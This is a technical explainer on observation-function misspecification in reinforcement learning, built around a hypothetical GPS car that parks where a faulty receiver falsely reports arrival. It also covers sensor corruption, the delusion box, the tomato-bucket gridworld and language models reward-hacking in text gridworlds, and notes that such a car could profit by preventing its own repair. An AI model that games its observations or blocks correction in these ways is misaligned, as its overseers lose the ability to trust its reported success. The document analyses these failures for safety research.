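# Observation-function misspecification: when faulty sensing makes an agent appear to have reached its goal

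## How an agent senses the world and how its success is judged

A bug in a self-driving car's GPS receiver makes the car appear to be at its destination when it is somewhere else. The program that drives the car gets a reward for arriving, and the receiver is its only source of information about the car's location, so the program can get the reward without driving there.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) made up this case in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* to illustrate what they called observation function misspecification. An observation function determines which sensor reading each state of the world produces. Designers assume a particular observation function when they decide what to reward, and misspecification occurs when it differs from the actual one. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program,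 called the agent, learns to act in ways that collect as much numerical reward as possible.

### The car as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe an agent with imperfect senses as facing a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The standard account in artificial intelligence comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, who start from a simpler model in which the agent always knows where it is. That model has four parts:

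- The states are the ways the world can be. For the car, a state might consist of its position, heading and speed.
- The actions are what the agent can do: accelerate, brake, turn, wait.
- The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Pressing the accelerator on an icy hill usually moves the car forward, and sometimes it doesn't.
- The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for each action in each state, for instance 1 whenever the car is at its destination and 0 everywhere else.

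"Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action.

The agent aims for a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps ahead adds 0.59. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to assuming that the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also favours the quickest way to get the reward, which matters when a false reading can produce the reward early. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total.

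In a POMDP, the agent receives a reading instead of observing the state directly. The definition adds a set of possible readings and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which is the probability of reading o after action a has brought the agent to state s′. For the car, the reading is the pair of coordinates from the receiver. Some definitions leave out the action. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a paper on missing data in such problems, defines the function as a map from states to probabilities of readings. This is equally general, because the state can always include the last action.

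Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces partial observability to two sources. The first is that several states can give the same reading. In his extreme example, two states always give the same reading, so the sensor can't tell them apart. The second is that one state can give different readings on different occasions. His smallest example of this has two states and a sensor that is correct 80% of the time.

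Neither of these is a fault in the sense that matters here. If the designers know that a sensor is right 80% of the time, they can put that figure into the model, and a good policy will allow for it, perhaps by measuring twice. POMDPs are designed to handle bad sensors, but the model must correctly describe how bad they are.

Coping with them takes memory, because a single reading may fit many states. A POMDP policy therefore chooses actions on the basis of the whole history of actions and readings, or of a summary of it called the belief state, which is a probability for each possible state. After action a and reading o, the agent updates its old belief b by Bayes' rule:

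b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability that the action took the agent to each state. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that would often produce the reading, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a corridor of four squares with the goal on the third. The agent gets one reading on the goal and a different reading on the other three squares, which look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; if a wall blocks the move, the agent stays put. Suppose the agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not get the goal reading. Its probabilities for squares 1 to 4 are then 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

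### Why the reward comes from readings

Everitt and Hutter argue that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, whereas the textbook reward function takes the state itself as input. A program has to compute the reward, and it has access only to sensor readings. Their model therefore computes the reward from the agent's history of readings and actions. For simplicity, it gives the agent and the reward function the same readings, though a designer could give them separate sensors.

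Simulation is the exception, because the simulator holds the full state and can easily compute a reward from it. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) uses such a reward to train a controller to calm a simulated chaotic flow. The same paper notes that practical applications offer only partial measurements, and that work on POMDPs commonly assumes an observable reward anyway. A simulator could likewise reward a car for its true position, but on a real road that position has to be measured with some instrument.

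So the path from the world to behaviour runs

state → reading → reward → action

or, in a simplified form of Everitt and Hutter's equations, oₜ = O(sₜ), then rₜ = R(o₁, …, oₜ), then the next action, which changes the state and starts the loop again. The designers care about the first item in the chain. The agent's training or planning responds to the third. Whatever the designers want from the state has to pass through O on its way to the reward, and if O produces the destination's coordinates for a garage across town, then R pays out in the garage. There need be no mistake anywhere in R.

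In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. This report calls the intended reward the true reward from here on. They also point out that the reward function R is easier to test than the observation function O. R is a program that takes a string of bits, so a tester can feed it any input and check the output. O takes a state of the world as its input, so testing it on a car in the garage requires someone to put the car there.

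Kaelbling and colleagues discussed a closely related problem in 1998. To find an optimal policy, they convert the reward on states into a reward on belief states by averaging R over the probabilities the agent assigns to states. They remark that this looks odd, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of observations and transitions, so they match the true probabilities and the averaged reward matches the true expected reward.

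That answer is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. Consider the corridor from Kaelbling and colleagues with one change: square 4 also produces the goal reading, and the agent's model omits this. The agent starts as before, moves east and gets the goal reading. It applies the update rule correctly and becomes certain that it is on the goal. The real probability is about 0.53, because square 4 accounts for almost half of the occasions on which the reading appears. If being on the goal earns a reward of 1, the agent expects a reward of 1 when the true expectation is about 0.53.

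Engineers have long studied wrong observation models, mostly out of concern that bad readings lead to bad actions. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, consider sensors that drift out of calibration or degrade after deployment, with a planned NASA lunar rover as one motivating case. They take a fixed policy and compute how far the observation function can deviate from the assumed one before the policy's value is no longer guaranteed to stay above a chosen threshold. In their model the reward still depends on the true state, so when a bad reading causes a bad action, the score falls. In Everitt and Hutter's chain the bad reading also enters the score, so the score can rise while performance falls, and nobody who watches only the score will notice. A false reading is therefore a worse problem when it enters the reward than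 when it only guides the agent's actions, even if the same defective receiver supplies both.

Everitt and Hutter also prove a simple bound on how far a score can mislead. After putting the designers' utility and the agent's utility on a common scale, they show that

true value ≥ value by the agent's own measure − misalignment

where misalignment is the expected size of the gap between the two utilities over the histories that the agent actually brings about. The last phrase does a lot of work. A car that never comes across the bug drives to the destination, its readings are accurate all the way, and the gap stays small. The identical receiver in a car with a better search procedure gives a large gap. Everitt and Hutter expected heuristic reward functions to go on being useful with weak agents, and to fail as agents came closer to fully optimising them.

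### Which way the function runs

Formally, an observation function maps states to readings. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (2026) describes it as assigning "to each state an observation". Descriptions of observation functions often reverse this direction or leave it vague. Even Spaan, whose formulas map states to readings, writes in his introduction that the observation model "relates possible observations to states", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that it turns readings into states.

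An agent interprets a reading by inferring the state from it. Kaelbling and colleagues assign this inference to a component they call the state estimator, which applies the update rule above. The controller in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* also uses a separate state estimator, which corrects a model's forecast of the flow whenever new measurements arrive.

The antenna, the electronics and the surroundings determine the observation function, whether or not anyone has written it down. Interpretation, by contrast, is an inference that relies on a written or learned model of that function. When two states produce the same reading, no inference from that reading alone can tell them apart.

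An error can occur in either step. If the receiver gives the destination's coordinates while the car is in the garage, the observation function no longer matches what the designers assumed, so an interpretation that was right under their assumption is now wrong. If the receiver correctly gives the garage's coordinates but the map software has the destination's address pinned to the garage, the reading is accurate but the inference from it is wrong. Both errors leave the passenger stranded, but replacing the receiver would help only with the first.

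The boundary between the two steps is partly a modelling choice, and Everitt and Hutter say the same of the boundary between state and observation. One option they mention, from earlier work by Hutter, takes the state to be the position of every atom in the universe and the observation to be the part that the agent observes. They mostly use a looser notion, in which the observation is the part of the world that directly affects the information in the agent's sensors. With GPS, for example, the same bug can belong to either step. A receiver calculates a position from satellite timing signals, so to the chip's designer, a bug in that calculation is an interpretation error. To the people who wrote the car's reward, the receiver is a sealed box that outputs coordinates, so the same bug is part of the observation function.

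Everitt and Hutter write that in most cases relevant to alignment, a function is misspecified relative to what the designer assumed about it when designing the agent's utility. By this standard, a poor sensor with an accurately stated error rate does not count as misspecification. A receiver that works as its manufacturer intended can still lead to misspecification, for instance if it repeats its last position when it loses the signal and the car's designers assumed every position was current.

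### Where the term comes from

The phrase comes from a checklist that Everitt and Hutter developed to systematically find where a reinforcement learning agent's goal can differ from its designers' goal. Their first step is to draw the agent and its surroundings as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their introductory example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads a security company to call.

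An addition to the usual notation lets a rule that connects causes to an effect have its own node. For example, a diagram can show an alarm and, separately, the function that determines when it goes off. The analyst can then treat the rule as uncertain or as something the agent might change.

In the second step, the analyst examines each node. For a function node, such as the reward function or the observation function, the analyst asks whether the designers could have misspecified it, whether something can mislead it, and whether the agent's actions or other causes can modify it. For a signal or state node, the analyst asks whether it can be misleading and whether anything can modify it inappropriately. One limitation, according to Everitt and Hutter, is that the method assumes objective time steps and objective channels for actions and observations. An agent that defines these differently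 from its designers could go wrong in ways the checklist does not catch.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate a misspecified reward function with a familiar case, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a few targets for points and never tried to win the race. They say in one sentence that the observation function may contain errors, and their only example is the GPS car, which they mark as hypothetical. They list this problem beside misleading observations and deliberate corruption of the sensors, which are different failures with different remedies.

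Everitt and colleagues' later paper on reward tampering supersedes the 2018 report, according to a note on the report's front page, and they have since published that paper as a peer-reviewed journal article. The car example reappears there with the added detail that the car stops driving once it has found the bug. The example now appears under the heading "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. Everitt and colleagues define this term by what the agent does to the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the input to the reward function.

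## The GPS example worked through in numbers

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a hypothetical car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. They give no distances or rewards, so the model below uses invented values and is simple enough to check by hand. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often this would happen.

The car starts on a straight road, 10 steps west of its destination. A car park in a side street is 3 steps from the start in the other direction. The receiver reports the destination's coordinates whenever the car is in the car park and is accurate everywhere else. The car gets an observed reward of 1 for each step when the reading shows the destination, and the true reward is 1 for each step when the car is actually there. The discount factor is 0.9, the run never ends, and the car can stay parked indefinitely.

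A reward of 1 at every step from step k onwards is worth

0.9ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.9ᵏ⁺² + … = 0.9ᵏ / (1 − 0.9)

which gives the two plans these values:

| Plan | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the destination | 0.9¹⁰ / 0.1 = 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Park in the side street | 0.9³ / 0.1 = 7.29 | 0 |

Parking in the side street is the optimal policy under the observed reward, but no policy is worse under the true reward. It scores higher than driving to the car park only because its observed rewards start seven steps sooner. Giving the car a single reward of 1 on arrival and ending the run there wouldn't fix this, because the side street would still score higher, 0.73 to 0.35.

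### Which faults attract the car

Suppose the fault is 12 steps away instead of 3. Parking there is worth 0.9¹² / 0.1 = 2.82, which is less than 3.49, so the car drives to the destination as its designers want, despite the defective receiver. If the fault is permanent, the car goes to whichever place is nearer, whatever the discount factor. If the passenger next asks for an address 13 steps away, and the bug now reports that address, the car goes to the fault instead because it is nearer. Short test drives might therefore not reveal the defect.

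An intermittent fault must occur fairly often to draw the car to the car park. If the car park shows the destination's coordinates with probability p at each step, parking there is worth 7.29p, which beats driving to the real destination only if p is above 0.9⁷, or 48%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to 93%, because the longer drive reduces the discounted reward by less. A lower probability is enough to keep a car in the car park once it is there. The destination is 13 steps away, so a car that has parked there for some other reason does better by staying if p is above 0.9¹², or 28%.

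The fault does not have to be permanent either. If the car can predict that the fault will last four steps, its best plan is to go to the car park, collect four rewards and then drive to the destination. That plan has an observed value of 3.86, compared with 3.49 for driving straight to the destination, but its true value is only 1.35.

In the reverse error, the receiver is accurate everywhere except at the real destination, where it shows the right coordinates with probability q and some other place the rest of the time. Driving there is worth 3.49q in observed reward and every other plan is worth nothing, so the car still goes for any q above zero. If q is zero, the passenger may never arrive, because no plan earns observed reward, but the car also has no incentive to drive to a wrong place. That changes if the receiver also falsely shows arrival somewhere else. The fault 12 steps away,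 which was harmless in the earlier case, becomes the better choice once q drops below 0.81.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested the same asymmetry on a robot arm that had to reach a target position. They trained one algorithm with randomly flipped rewards. In some runs they rewarded the arm at wrong positions (false positives), and in others they withheld the reward at right ones (false negatives). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. They note that the arm must still get a reward for some readings of the goal, which matches the requirement that q be above zero.

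Lin and colleagues' false positives were spread evenly over all the wrong positions, so they harmed learning but left the target with the highest average reward. A fault concentrated in one place, like the car park, also changes which policy is best, so it should do more harm than their experiment measured. Their remedy would not catch such a fault. It rewards the agent only when its reading exactly matches the goal's reading, on the reasoning that identical readings must come from identical states, but the car park can produce the same reading as the goal.

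Research on language models supports this. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that when models grade their own answers during training, rewarding wrong answers does much more damage than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error is the same. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which studies rewards from models that compare images with written instructions, offers one explanation. An agent rewarded for an instruction it has not carried out will underestimate how far it is from the goal, since it still has to go back and do that step.

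However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a missing reward can speed up training if it falls on a mediocre output that the learner would otherwise linger on. If the designers also gave the car a small reward for stopping one street short of the destination, a receiver that failed in that street might therefore help. The same paper shows that a false reward too small to change the best choice can still slow learning, so the fault 12 steps away may delay a learner even though a perfect planner ignores it.

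### Finding the fault by calculation and by trial

A planner works out the values backwards. The value of a place is the reward there plus 0.9 times the value of the best next place. A place where the reading shows the destination at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The two squares between the car park and the start are worth 9 and 8.1. The square just east of the start is worth 6.56, because the best plan from there is to turn round and drive the four steps to the car park. At the start, the planner compares 8.1 with 6.56 and turns towards the car park. Driving to the destination is better only for a car that starts at least four steps further east.

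The car chooses to park in the side street only if its model includes the receiver's fault. If it models the receiver as accurate everywhere, it expects no reward there and drives to the destination. But if it parks in the side street once by chance and then corrects its model, it will go back there on the next trip. A correct sensor model makes a POMDP agent behave well when its reward depends on the state, but it makes this car useless because the reward depends on the reading.

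Everitt and Hutter also discuss model-free agents, which have no explicit model of the world and only learn estimates of how much reward each action leads to. If such a car begins by moving left or right at random, it will reach the car park before the destination with probability 10/13, or 77%. While it stays there, its estimate for the car park climbs from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and on towards 10, and over later trips the estimates for the squares on the way climb towards 9 and 8.1. The car ends up with the same values as the planner without having represented a receiver or a bug. If it happens to reach the real destination first, it may settle there, in which case it finds the fault only if it keeps trying other moves.

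Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, saw learners settle early in this way. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on small grid tasks, including a boat race in which stepping back and forth over one tile earns reward without any progress round the track. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden score for completing laps ended near 0, when about 50 was possible. The runs with the larger model stopped before training had fully converged. The models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. The flaw in the boat race is in the reward function, not a sensor, but a nearby false arrival is likewise easier to find than a distant real one.

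An agent can do this without intending to cheat. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a grid in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them and gets a reward for each plant that looks watered. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered, so staying there gives the maximum observed reward while the plants dry out. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like switching on a sprinkler. The car has the same problem, because a real short cut that reached the destination in three steps would produce the same rewards as the car park does.

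Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the tomato grid and their other tasks. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. On tasks where a hidden performance measure differed from that reward, both did badly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with the difference.

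Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version of the tomato grid to four language models with no training on it. The prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, or tell the models to water anything. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in plants actually watered, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. These scores don't show that GPT-5-mini was dishonest or that Qwen3 was honest. A model that enters the bucket cell by accident gets the same inflated score as one that goes there for the reward. Qwen3's score was also far below the roughly 15 that Çağatan and Zhao estimate to be possible, so it may have kept missing the bucket.

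### The misled car and the rewarded car

A car can stop in the side street because it believes it has arrived, or because it gets the reward there even though it knows it hasn't. The two cases look the same to a bystander but need different fixes.

Take the misled car first, and suppose that its designers have made it plan for the true reward, averaged over its belief state. It has kept track of its own movements, and before it looks at the receiver it gives a probability of 1% to being at the destination and 99% to being in the car park. According to its model, the receiver shows the destination's coordinates 99% of the time at the destination and 0.1% of the time in the car park. The reading then shows the destination, and Bayes' rule gives

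0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

so the car is 91% sure that it has arrived, and it stays. Now correct the model, so that the car park produces this reading every time. The same calculation gives 1%, and the car drives on. A better model of the receiver was all it needed.

The rewarded car can have that better model and the same 1% belief, but it still stays, because its reward comes from the reading and is still 1 at every step. Telling the car where it is makes no difference. Repairing the receiver would make a difference, because the car's expected future reward would drop from 9 for staying to 2.54 for the 13-step drive to the destination. If the car could foresee the repair and find a way to prevent it, doing so would earn it more reward.

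One way to distinguish the misled car from the rewarded car is to give the car its true position through a channel it trusts, since only the misled car then leaves. The published example fits the rewarded car better, because the car in it "finds" the bug. The later version from Everitt and colleagues fits the rewarded car better still, because the car stops driving after the discovery.

### The misalignment bound

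Everitt and Hutter's definition of misalignment puts a number on the gap between the two columns of the table. It starts from two utility functions. The designers' utility u depends on the sequence of states. The agent's utility ũ depends on the history h of its actions and readings. To compare them, Everitt and Hutter convert the first into a function of histories by taking its average over the state sequences that could lie behind a given history in the actual environment:

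u*(h) = E[u(states) | h]

The misalignment of an agent that starts out with policy π is then

E[ |u*(h) − ũ(h)| ]

where the average runs over the histories that π brings about. They first rescale both utilities to have mean 0 and mean square 1, so that the choice of units can't affect the result. Their proof of the bound doesn't use the rescaling, so the raw numbers from the GPS model will serve to check it.

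The true value equals the agent's own value minus the difference between the averages of ũ and u*. That difference is at most the average size of the gap between ũ and u*, which is the misalignment. So the true value is at least the agent's value minus the misalignment.

For the car that parks in the side street, ũ is 7.29 and u* is 0. The misalignment is 7.29, so the bound is 0 ≥ 7.29 − 7.29. For a car that drives to the destination with the same receiver and reward function, ũ and u* are both 3.49, so the misalignment is 0 and the bound is 3.49 ≥ 3.49 − 0.

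The bound is exact in both cases because the observed reward is never below the true one. It becomes loose when the receiver misses arrivals. Suppose a car drives to a destination that its receiver never recognises. Its observed value is 0, and its true value and misalignment are both 3.49, so the bound guarantees only that the true value is at least −3.49. The definition treats over-reward and under-reward of the same size as equally misaligned, although only over-reward leads the car to the wrong place.

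The misalignment figure also doesn't distinguish the misled car from the rewarded car. Both have a misalignment of 7.29 because the conversion of u uses the actual environment, not the agent's beliefs. For the same reason, nobody can determine the misalignment from the car's own log, which contains a run of destination readings and a total of 7.29, without finding out where the car is. How much an agent could learn about its real goal from such a log is a separate question with its own formal results.

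### Rewards for what the agent sees

The designers can't solve the problem by changing the reward for the destination reading. If they raise it from 1 to 5, both plans are worth five times as much, and the car park plan is still worth more. Alex Turner (2019) makes a more general argument in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*. He imagines a reward function that scores each image from an agent's camera as a wise and moral person would after long reflection. Even this could fail, he argues, because many states of the world produce the same image. An image of people dying might be real or a perfect fake, and no score for the image can be right in both cases.

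Turner's argument applies even if the camera has no defect. Designers who understand the camera completely may still be unable to tell from one image which state produced it. With the GPS bug, the designers also don't know which states share a reading.

He concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment, not of the reward function alone. A summary in the comments under his post gives the example of someone who wants an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This could work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

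The GPS model supports Turner's point. A reward function on single readings can send the car to the destination. If the designers set a penalty of 2.3 for each of the two positions on the way to the car park, parking there is worth 7.29 − 2.3 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.36, just below the 3.49 for driving to the destination. But they could choose those penalties only if they already knew where the fault was, and then they would do better to fix the receiver. The penalties also have nothing to do with whether it is bad to be in that street. Turner complains that such a reward function is no longer used to grade what the agent sees, only to steer its behaviour.

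He limits the claim to farsighted agents that can compute the best policy, can't fully observe their environment, and receive rewards that depend on the current observation or the last few. The claim doesn't cover methods that grade whole sequences of observations. In the GPS case, the sequence would show the car jumping 12 steps in one move.

Turner has since added a notice to the copy on his own site, *against rewards over observations*, that he no longer endorses the essay because it treats reward functions as specifying goals. His later essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in deep reinforcement learning, reward changes the network during training by reinforcing the computations that led to the reward, and that the trained agent will not come to value reward for its own sake.

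This objection doesn't apply to the planner, which computes which route has the higher observed reward. For a trained car, the training location matters a good deal. A car that trained only where the receiver was accurate has learned to drive to destinations. It has not learned to turn off towards a fault it has never encountered, even though it would get more reward there. If the car trained around the side street, the reward has repeatedly reinforced the turn towards the car park, and the car will probably take that turn whether or not anything in its network represents reward.

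## How a faulty observation function differs from misleading and corrupted observations

The GPS bug comes last in a short list that Everitt and Hutter give of ways in which an agent's readings can earn it reward for a task it hasn't done. They sort the list under three headings:

- Observation corruption. The agent interferes with its sensors so that they report mainly high-reward readings. A surveillance agent that gets more reward when there is less crime short-circuits its cameras, and from then on no crime appears.
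- Misleading observations. Nobody has interfered with the sensors, but the readings leave out what matters. A vacuum-cleaning robot that gets reward for seeing no dirt points its camera at the clean parts of the room.
- Observation function misspecification. The function from states to readings contains an error, such as the GPS bug.

Everitt and Hutter don't regard any of these problems as much safer than the others, because in each example the shortcut removes nearly all of the agent's incentive to do what its designers want. But they need different fixes. A technician can replace the car's receiver. The vacuum robot's camera works properly, so the robot needs a wider view or a second camera. The surveillance cameras also worked until the agent disconnected them, and if a technician reconnects them, the agent may disconnect them again.

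Observations can be corrupted even when the sensor is undamaged. In another of their examples, a factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function classify the job as finished. The robot's camera still works, but the robot has changed the scene in front of it. Researchers had already designed Stop signs that fool self-driving cars in a similar way.

The most extreme case is the "delusion box". Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent that can set its own inputs to any values. They model it on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, and compare versions that seek reward, a particular goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. The LessWrong entry *delusion box* explains that the reward-seeking version would use the box because its utility depends only on its inputs, so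 it gains by setting them to signal the maximum reward, regardless of what happens outside. An agent that seeks accurate predictions also has a reason to use the box, since an input that never changes is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use it, since it would learn nothing from inputs it set itself.

### Did the agent change the sensor?

Most of these cases can be told apart by whether the agent's action changed the observation function or only took the agent to a state where the function was already wrong. In the numerical model of the GPS car, any car with the same receiver would get the destination's coordinates in the car park, whether before this car arrived or after it leaves, so this is misspecification. The surveillance cameras would have shown a burglary yesterday, but because of the agent's action they won't show one today, so this is corruption.

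The vacuum robot fits neither answer. Its camera shows whatever is in front of it, as the designers assumed, before and after the robot turns. If there is a mistake, the designers made it when they wrote the reward function, by treating a picture without dirt as a sign of a room without dirt. This makes misleading observations hard to distinguish from reward-function misspecification. They have their own heading because Everitt and Hutter's checklist covers signals and functions separately.

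The checklist also allows for sensors that change without any action by the agent, such as when ice forms on an antenna or grit scratches a lens. For most purposes, an iced-up antenna counts as misspecification, because the designers assumed that the receiver would stay as it was and the car did nothing to change it.

A more serious difficulty arises if the state includes the position of every atom, including those in the cameras and their cables, as in the option from Hutter's earlier work. Physics then determines the observation function, and the agent cannot change it. Cutting a camera cable takes the world to a state in which that function gives a black picture, so every case of corruption becomes a case of moving to a state where the reading is wrong. The question is useful only once someone has decided which part of the world counts as the sensor.

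### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues build that decision into their notation. They write the reading as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

where Θᴼ is a parameter that describes how the reading depends on the features of the state that matter for the task. It works like the setting of an instrument. The designers assume some setting when they write the reward function. If the actual setting is different from the start and the agent leaves it alone, the observation function is misspecified. If the setting starts out as assumed and the agent changes it, the agent has corrupted its observations. A vacuum robot that turns towards a clean corner does neither, as long as the designers expected the camera to turn.

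One example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the most recent observation of that area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. In the intended solution, the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and stops.

Two special tiles let the agent change Θᴼ. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the agent's camera lens, which move with the agent. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by visiting the tile that adds fake diamonds until they fill its view, and then walking to the goal area. It does not need to bring any real diamonds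 there.

They draw this problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows the agent's decisions, its rewards and the things in between. The path that worries them is

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

in which an action changes the sensor setting, the setting changes the reading, and the reading changes the reward. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. The diagram alone can't establish such a goal, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. A missing path is more informative, since it rules the goal out.

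The car with a permanently faulty side street has no arrow from its actions to Θᴼ. It gets its undeserved reward along the path

A → S → O → R

by changing its position, which changes the reading, which changes the reward. An honest car gets its reward along exactly the same path. A designer can try to build an agent that has nothing to gain from changing Θᴼ, but that would do nothing about the side street.

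An agent has less incentive to tamper when it shares a sensor with the reward function, as it does in the grid, because covering the lens may also deprive the agent of information it needs. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this deterrent. The agent can then tamper with the reward function's sensor and still observe its environment through its own.

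### Where the GPS bug belongs

The 2021 paper lists the GPS car as an example of RF-input tampering, along with the fake diamonds, the delusion box and virtual-reality headsets, which people build partly to make their circumstances seem more interesting than they are. The paper divides reward tampering into only two kinds, influence on the reward function and influence on its input, so it has no separate category for a receiver that was faulty from the start.

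Whether the car tampers depends on the definition. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship between task-relevant features and the reward function's observations beyond its "intended range of variation". Loosely, they define this relationship by what the input would have been if someone had intervened on a task-relevant feature one step earlier. The relationship also changes when an agent with a shared camera turns its head, but nobody would call that tampering.

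This gives a practical test, but the published example doesn't include enough detail about the bug to apply it. Suppose the bug affects only one place, as in the car-park model. If someone lifts the car out of the car park and onto the main road, the receiver shows the main road. The receiver always gave the wrong reading for the car park, and driving there did not change how it responds to the car's position. Now suppose the car can trigger the bug, perhaps by restarting the receiver at the wrong moment, and the receiver then shows the destination wherever the car is. Lifting the car onto the main road no longer changes the reading. This is plainly tampering, because the car has broken the link between its position and the reading.

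The 2018 wording fits both sorts of bug, but the later wording, in which the car stops driving once it has found the bug, fits the second sort better. A car that can call up the destination's coordinates at home never has to move again, whereas a car that depends on a faulty side street still has to drive there whenever it starts from somewhere else.

Everitt and colleagues also exclude cases from RF-input tampering when an agent visits a state with unintended high reward without influencing the relationship between the task and the input. They count this as gaming the reward function, a broader category that includes input tampering. The car in the car park seems to be an excluded case, since it only visits a state where the reward is too high.

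One can argue the opposite by describing the task more coarsely. Suppose the only task-relevant feature is whether the car has arrived. Before the car arrives, its reading is correct on the main road, but in the car park it falsely shows that the car has arrived. Driving from one to the other therefore changes how the reading depends on arrival, well outside any range the designers had in mind. If the feature is instead the car's exact position, the drive changes nothing about the receiver. The definition doesn't fix how finely to describe the feature, so it allows both labels. The finer description is more useful to an engineer because it correctly suggests fixing the receiver, which the car never altered.

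The phrase "task-relevant features" also matters in a case Everitt and colleagues imagine, where an agent puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state is unchanged and there seems to be no tampering. But the reading no longer depends on the features that matter for the task. For example, a vacuum robot might get the same image from a clean corner as from a photograph of one. If somebody then spills flour in the corner, the image changes only for a robot without the photograph. If the flour lands behind the robot instead, the image doesn't change in either case, so even a direct view of the corner can mislead.

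### The bucket over the agent's head

The tomato-watering grid that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 is the best-known experiment on observations that an agent can alter, and it shows how small the difference between a faulty observation function and corrupted observations can be. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out per time step. If an agent stays in the bucket cell, where every plant looks watered, a plant that was watered at the start has a 22% chance of still being wet after 50 steps and a 5% chance after 100, the full length of an episode.

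Leike and colleagues trained each of their two algorithms for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. They needed a good deal of tuning to learn this because they explored by making random moves, which is an inefficient way to search a grid. The experiment therefore shows how these algorithms behave when training goes well and the designers have placed the shortcut where the agent can reach it.

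In the program, the bucket is just a cell with a fixed rule, although Leike and colleagues describe it as a way for the agent to manipulate its sensors. The plants look watered while the agent is in that cell and appear in their true state once it leaves. A list of cells and their readings would look much the same for the tomato grid as for the road with the faulty car park.

Intervening on the task-relevant feature does tell the two apart. If someone dries out a plant while the agent is in the bucket cell, the reading stays the same, so the agent has cut the plants off from the reading. The agent does this through its position, which is separate from the state of the plants. For the GPS car, position is itself the task-relevant feature, so there is no separate fact for the car to hide from the receiver. The bucket counts as tampering on this test, as Leike and colleagues' description suggests,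 even though their program contains no sensor that the agent can break.

The more recent results with language models are harder to interpret. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version of this grid, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 in observed reward and 3.64 in plants actually watered, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 7.78 and 3.78. Çağatan and Zhao describe the GPT models' results, including the larger gap for GPT-5-mini, as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But they estimate that an observed reward of about 55 was possible in their 50-step episodes. An agent that went straight to the bucket and stayed there would come close to that, whereas GPT-5-mini reached only about a quarter of it. These models evidently spent some time in the bucket cell but, unlike the trained learners of 2017, did not settle there.

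### What "deliberate" adds

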